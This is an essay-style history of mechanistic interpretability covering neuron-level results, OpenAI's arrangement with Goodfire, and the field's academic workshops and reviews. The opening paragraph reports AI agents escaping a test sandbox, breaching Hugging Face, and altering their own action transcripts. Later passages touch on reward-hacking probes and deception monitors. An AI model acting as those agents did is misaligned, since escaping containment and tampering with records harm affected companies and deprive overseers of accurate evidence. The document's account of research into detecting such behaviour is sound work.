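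An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard it is to investigate without such tools. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents had looked for ways to edit those transcripts, and that METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found neither "activation" nor "interpretability". The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not examine its internals afterwards.

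Access might not have been enough. Lindsey considers translating activations into text the most promising approach, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are built on tools of this kind. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Goodfire made the strongest recent argument for the ambitious aim. Cammarata blames the field's retreat from single neurons on superposition, the theory that when a network runs out of neurons, it packs unrelated things into the same ones.

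In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog detectors, and they published it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron collects the spread-out signal. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to be an example.

The rest concerns language models, where early results had been poor. The 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer Chinese model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The audit counted a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. Many jobs that seemed unrelated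 had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

These percentages depend on judgement, as Cammarata admits, because somebody has to decide how weak an activation must be to be ignored and how different two jobs must be to count as two. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used tests that depend less on judgement. In another Qwen model, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. From the description alone, a second model could tell a passage that made the neuron fire from random text 95 per cent of the time. Substituting activations predicted from the description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage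 caused by removing a neuron, though only where the neuron fires strongly.

This is much better than anyone reported in 2023, but some of the numbers overstate how well the method works. Random text is an easy comparison, because even the description "places in America" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders also applies to neurons, since a 2.9 per cent rise in loss may correspond to a larger drop in ability than readers would expect.

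testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work and asked which texts Goodfire had used. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, so the post proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggested a simple standard: an explanation should tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt does.

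Support came from Anthropic's Fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) agreed that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and tested whether they are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so by the DeepMind team's standard they are worse than a simple probe at detection. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons need no labelled examples, however, which matters when nobody yet knows what to look for. That is normal when auditing altered models for hidden behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor do this.

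Goodfire does not rely entirely on this argument and also does pragmatic interpretability. A month before Cammarata's essay, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

### OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire

The breaches of summer 2026 led OpenAI to seek outside help. While its staff tried to work out what had happened, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed buying Goodfire for at least four times its February value. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata,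 his former employee. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire declined the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

OpenAI and Goodfire settled on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce, a non-profit that also studies model internals. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said the findings are mainly for its internal researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

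Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked like contract work. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

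## How did it become an academic subject?

Academics were studying the internals of language models before most people had heard of mechanistic interpretability. They had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and their own track at the ACL conference from 2020. The newcomers drawn to Olah's work mostly published on internet forums and had little contact with the academics until 2023, when the two groups began to argue over who had discovered what. The two groups have run workshops together since 2024. There are now review articles on the subject, and some universities teach it.

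### The researchers who were already there

The older community is called NLP interpretability, after natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. At first its members mostly studied recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and asked what these networks had learned about grammar. Transformers then became the dominant models in the field, and many more people wanted to know how they worked.

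Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and two years later ACL opened a main-conference track called "Interpretability and Analysis".

Much of the early work resembled today's. Researchers trained probes, linked attention heads to grammatical relations and looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. In many of the neuron studies they also changed the neuron's activation to check that it mattered. They argued about whether a correlation between an activation and a concept showed anything about how the model worked.

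The newcomers had little reason to come across this literature. Olah's first circuits were in image models, where the approach was new, and in 2020 computer vision still dominated machine learning. Saphra found that that year's ICML papers were over three times as likely to cite CVPR, a leading vision conference, as to cite any ACL conference. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, the subject already had five years of papers. Many who followed them came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They often joined because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger.

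Until about mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers in this community shared most of their results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with academics. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides started with work from 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers did not know that the community was growing, and its newer members may have taken the NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest.

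### The charge of reinvention

In 2023 the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Redwood's paper on the "Bob and Alice" circuit, for example, appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. NLP researchers then complained on social media that the newcomers were ignoring their work. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but said it left out about five years of research on the same topics.

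Activation patching is an example of credit going to the wrong people. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used the technique to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a language model may favour "she" over "he". The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same sentence about a man, and measured how far the prediction moved towards "he". Atticus Geiger and colleagues used a version of the technique the same year.

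Nanda's guide instead credited the 2022 ROME paper on editing facts, which cites Vig's paper. Belinkov co-authored both papers. The connection to Vig's work was therefore in the research literature but not in the guide that beginners read.

Earlier researchers lost credit, and the field also had to repeat one of their debates. By 2024 researchers were arguing that the features found by sparse autoencoders needed causal tests, as NLP researchers had already argued about probes. But some of the newcomers' findings went further than earlier work. NLP researchers had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how two heads operate together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, write that these discoveries excited their colleagues.

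According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and think nobody should take their energy, or the opportunities they brought, for granted.

Both sides then tried to close the gap. Belinkov publicly invited the newcomers to submit to ACL venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023. By then the newcomers were submitting more to general machine learning conferences, but Nanda conceded that they had not made the same effort with specialist NLP venues. ACL's restrictions on preprints (papers posted online before review) had discouraged some of them from submitting there, but ACL has since changed that policy.

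### Why NLP researchers adopted the label

Many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, partly to signal that they were following the newcomers' research. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point to ordinary incentives. Professors want students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had observed that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it, and student societies at some elite universities held discussions of it with free pizza.

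Researchers could adopt the name without changing their methods, since a probing paper already fitted the broad sense of the phrase. The two groups kept some separate interests. NLP researchers were more likely to use linguistics or automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the newcomers concentrated on circuits and how models develop abilities during training.

### From Vienna to Seoul

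The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, as part of ICML. Its seven organisers included Nanda and Lawrence Chan, an author of the causal scrubbing post, from AI safety, and Geiger and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, who had worked in NLP interpretability. On the workshop website (ICML, 2024), the organisers still defined the subject as reverse-engineering, and wrote that industry and academia still seemed to work in fairly separate threads, each with its own terms. This time the section on activation patching cited Vig's 2020 paper.

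The workshop's rules suited people who were used to forums. Authors could submit four or eight pages, and the organisers also welcomed software, tutorials and negative results. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The workshop published no formal proceedings, so authors could still send the same paper to a conference or journal. It did not take papers that a peer-reviewed venue had already accepted.

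The workshop received 143 submissions and accepted 93, or 65 per cent. The top three papers won prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250, and the winner was about how language models represent categories and hierarchies. Saphra sat on the panel with Geiger, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy. One suggested topic was whether mechanistic methods could beat simpler ones in a "fair fight", which became central to DeepMind's change of direction the next year. The organisers' list of non-mechanistic methods to beat included the approach from the paper Belinkov had criticised. This means that not everyone accused of ignoring NLP research counted as a mechanistic interpretability researcher.

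Nanda called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy as an academic subject, meaning the legitimacy came first. That seems right, since by 2024 large companies had interpretability teams and leading conferences had accepted the field's papers.

The second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew 320 submissions and more than 600 attendees. Its call for papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) invited anything that would improve "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", and no longer mentioned reverse-engineering. The NeurIPS programme lists twelve organisers, including Wiegreffe, whose history of the phrase had appeared a year earlier, and Julius Adebayo, lead author of the critical paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. CogInterp, a separate workshop on the same programme, defined its subject as lying between tests of behaviour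 and mechanistic interpretability.

The third workshop was in Seoul in July 2026, again at ICML. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the organisers had designed the programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. DeepMind had announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability seven months earlier. The workshop received 801 submissions for about 200 poster places, so the organisers accepted some papers as virtual posters.

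Workshop submissions had more than quintupled in two years, but that overstates how much the field grew. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), the programme chairs, describe reading some abstracts three times without understanding what they claimed. They ran all the submissions and reviews through a detector for AI-written text, which measures only writing style and not whether AI did the research. AI-like writing had become more common, especially in single-author papers. Those papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026, and one person was first author on six papers.

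Single-author papers explain only part of the increase. Without them, submissions still rose from about 130 to about 600. A change in the rules may also have contributed. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) allowed papers the main conference had already accepted, which the 2024 workshop had refused. Major AI conferences were growing quickly too.

In more than 90 per cent of the papers that the workshop chose as spotlights, the detector flagged less than a quarter of the text. AI writing was more of a problem in the reviews. The detector flagged at least some text in half of the 2026 reviews, and all of the text in 17 per cent. Arditi and colleagues also found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both a human-written and an AI-written review. On average, these papers scored 1.38 points higher in the AI-written reviews. Peer review was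 supposed to give the field a check that forum posts lacked, so AI-written reviews weaken one of the benefits of becoming academic.

Smaller meetings brought together people who worked near each other or on the same kind of model. The programme of NEMI (2024), the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, included Max Tegmark of MIT, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, David Bau of Northeastern University and Belinkov. Students from all three universities presented posters.

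Another group proposed a workshop on vision models at CVPR and described it on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding. The organisers knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. They argued that most interpretability research was shifting to language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision models, although the field had begun with an image classifier.

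### Two reviews

A review article gives a new field a work that students can read and other researchers can cite. Writing one also requires deciding what belongs to the field. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published two reviews of mechanistic interpretability within about a year, and they differed on what the field includes.

Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves of the University of Amsterdam wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* because the most accessible introductions to the field were scattered across blogs and lists. They organised it rather like a textbook. It begins with concepts, some set out as numbered definitions and hypotheses, then covers methods, existing research, its value for AI safety and the remaining challenges.

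The review by Sharkey and colleagues had 29 authors from companies, non-profits and universities, including Bau, Geiger, Geva, Nanda and Tegmark. Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funded the project, and the review includes a note that individual authors may not agree with all of it. It came out as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal that September. It lists the problems researchers have yet to solve rather than introducing the subject from the beginning.

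The two reviews differ most clearly over whether work with probes counts as mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves separate the field from concept-based interpretability, which starts from a human concept and looks for it inside the model, often with a probe. They distinguish mechanistic interpretability by its ambition to reverse-engineer the whole network and its concern with safety. Sharkey and colleagues include concept-based work, so in their account a researcher can either split a network into parts and ask what each one does, or choose a concept and look for the parts that represent it. They define the field as the study of the mechanisms that let a network generalise, or apply what it learned in training to new cases.

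Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems into methods, applications and social questions. One problem with current methods is that sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations, but the mechanisms are in its weights. A researcher may know which features are active at two points in a network and still not know how the network computed the later features from the earlier ones.

One application is checking models for deception. A feature that is active when a model deceives someone may help cause the deception, or may only respond to deception, as it would when the model processes a novel about a fraudster. Researchers may find it hard to tell these cases apart, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor that flags both would still catch the dangerous one.

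One social problem is that outsiders exaggerate the field's progress. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and cite it as an example of lobbyists using modest progress in interpretability to argue against regulation.

### Papers, courses and posts

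Other academics soon wrote reviews too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, of Wrocław University of Science and Technology, listed several in November 2025, along with work by philosophers such as Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook. Philosophers of science had long debated what it means to explain something by its mechanism, usually with examples from biology and neuroscience, and neural networks were a new case to consider.

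Papers on mechanistic interpretability are hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found isolated works between 2010 and 2022 and 23 publications in 2024. "Interpretable machine learning" returned 960 for that year. The count of 23 is certainly too low, since the Vienna workshop alone accepted 93 papers. The database does not cover blogs and forums, and many researchers do relevant work without using the phrase. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone overcounts, because it also finds papers from biology, physics and engineering that have nothing to do with neural networks.

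The two communities have also moved closer in their research. Sparse autoencoders, which the newcomers made popular, now feature at BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, whose *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for evaluating them. The main ICML conference in 2026 had a session of talks on interpretability and cognition. According to ICML's *Oral 1E Understanding*, it opened with a paper by Biderman, Saphra, Fazl Barez and others, who argued that researchers should study how models change during training instead of only the finished models. Barez had helped organise the Vienna workshop.

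There are examples of universities teaching the subject, but no good count of them. In November 2026, the University of Oxford announced another survey of the field in *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*. In the survey, Barez, his colleague Tung-Yu Wu and collaborators propose judging an explanation by its accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. The work has already informed teaching at the University of Edinburgh and will be the basis of a course that Barez is due to give at Oxford in early 2027. The group is also planning a handbook.

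Evidence about university posts is equally patchy. Barez leads a laboratory at Oxford that studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. By October 2025, Wiegreffe was an assistant professor at the University of Maryland and John Hewitt was one at Columbia, according to the Interplay workshop's *Schedule*. Both had learned the subject in the older NLP interpretability community, where Hewitt had helped develop some of the controls that made probes more trustworthy.
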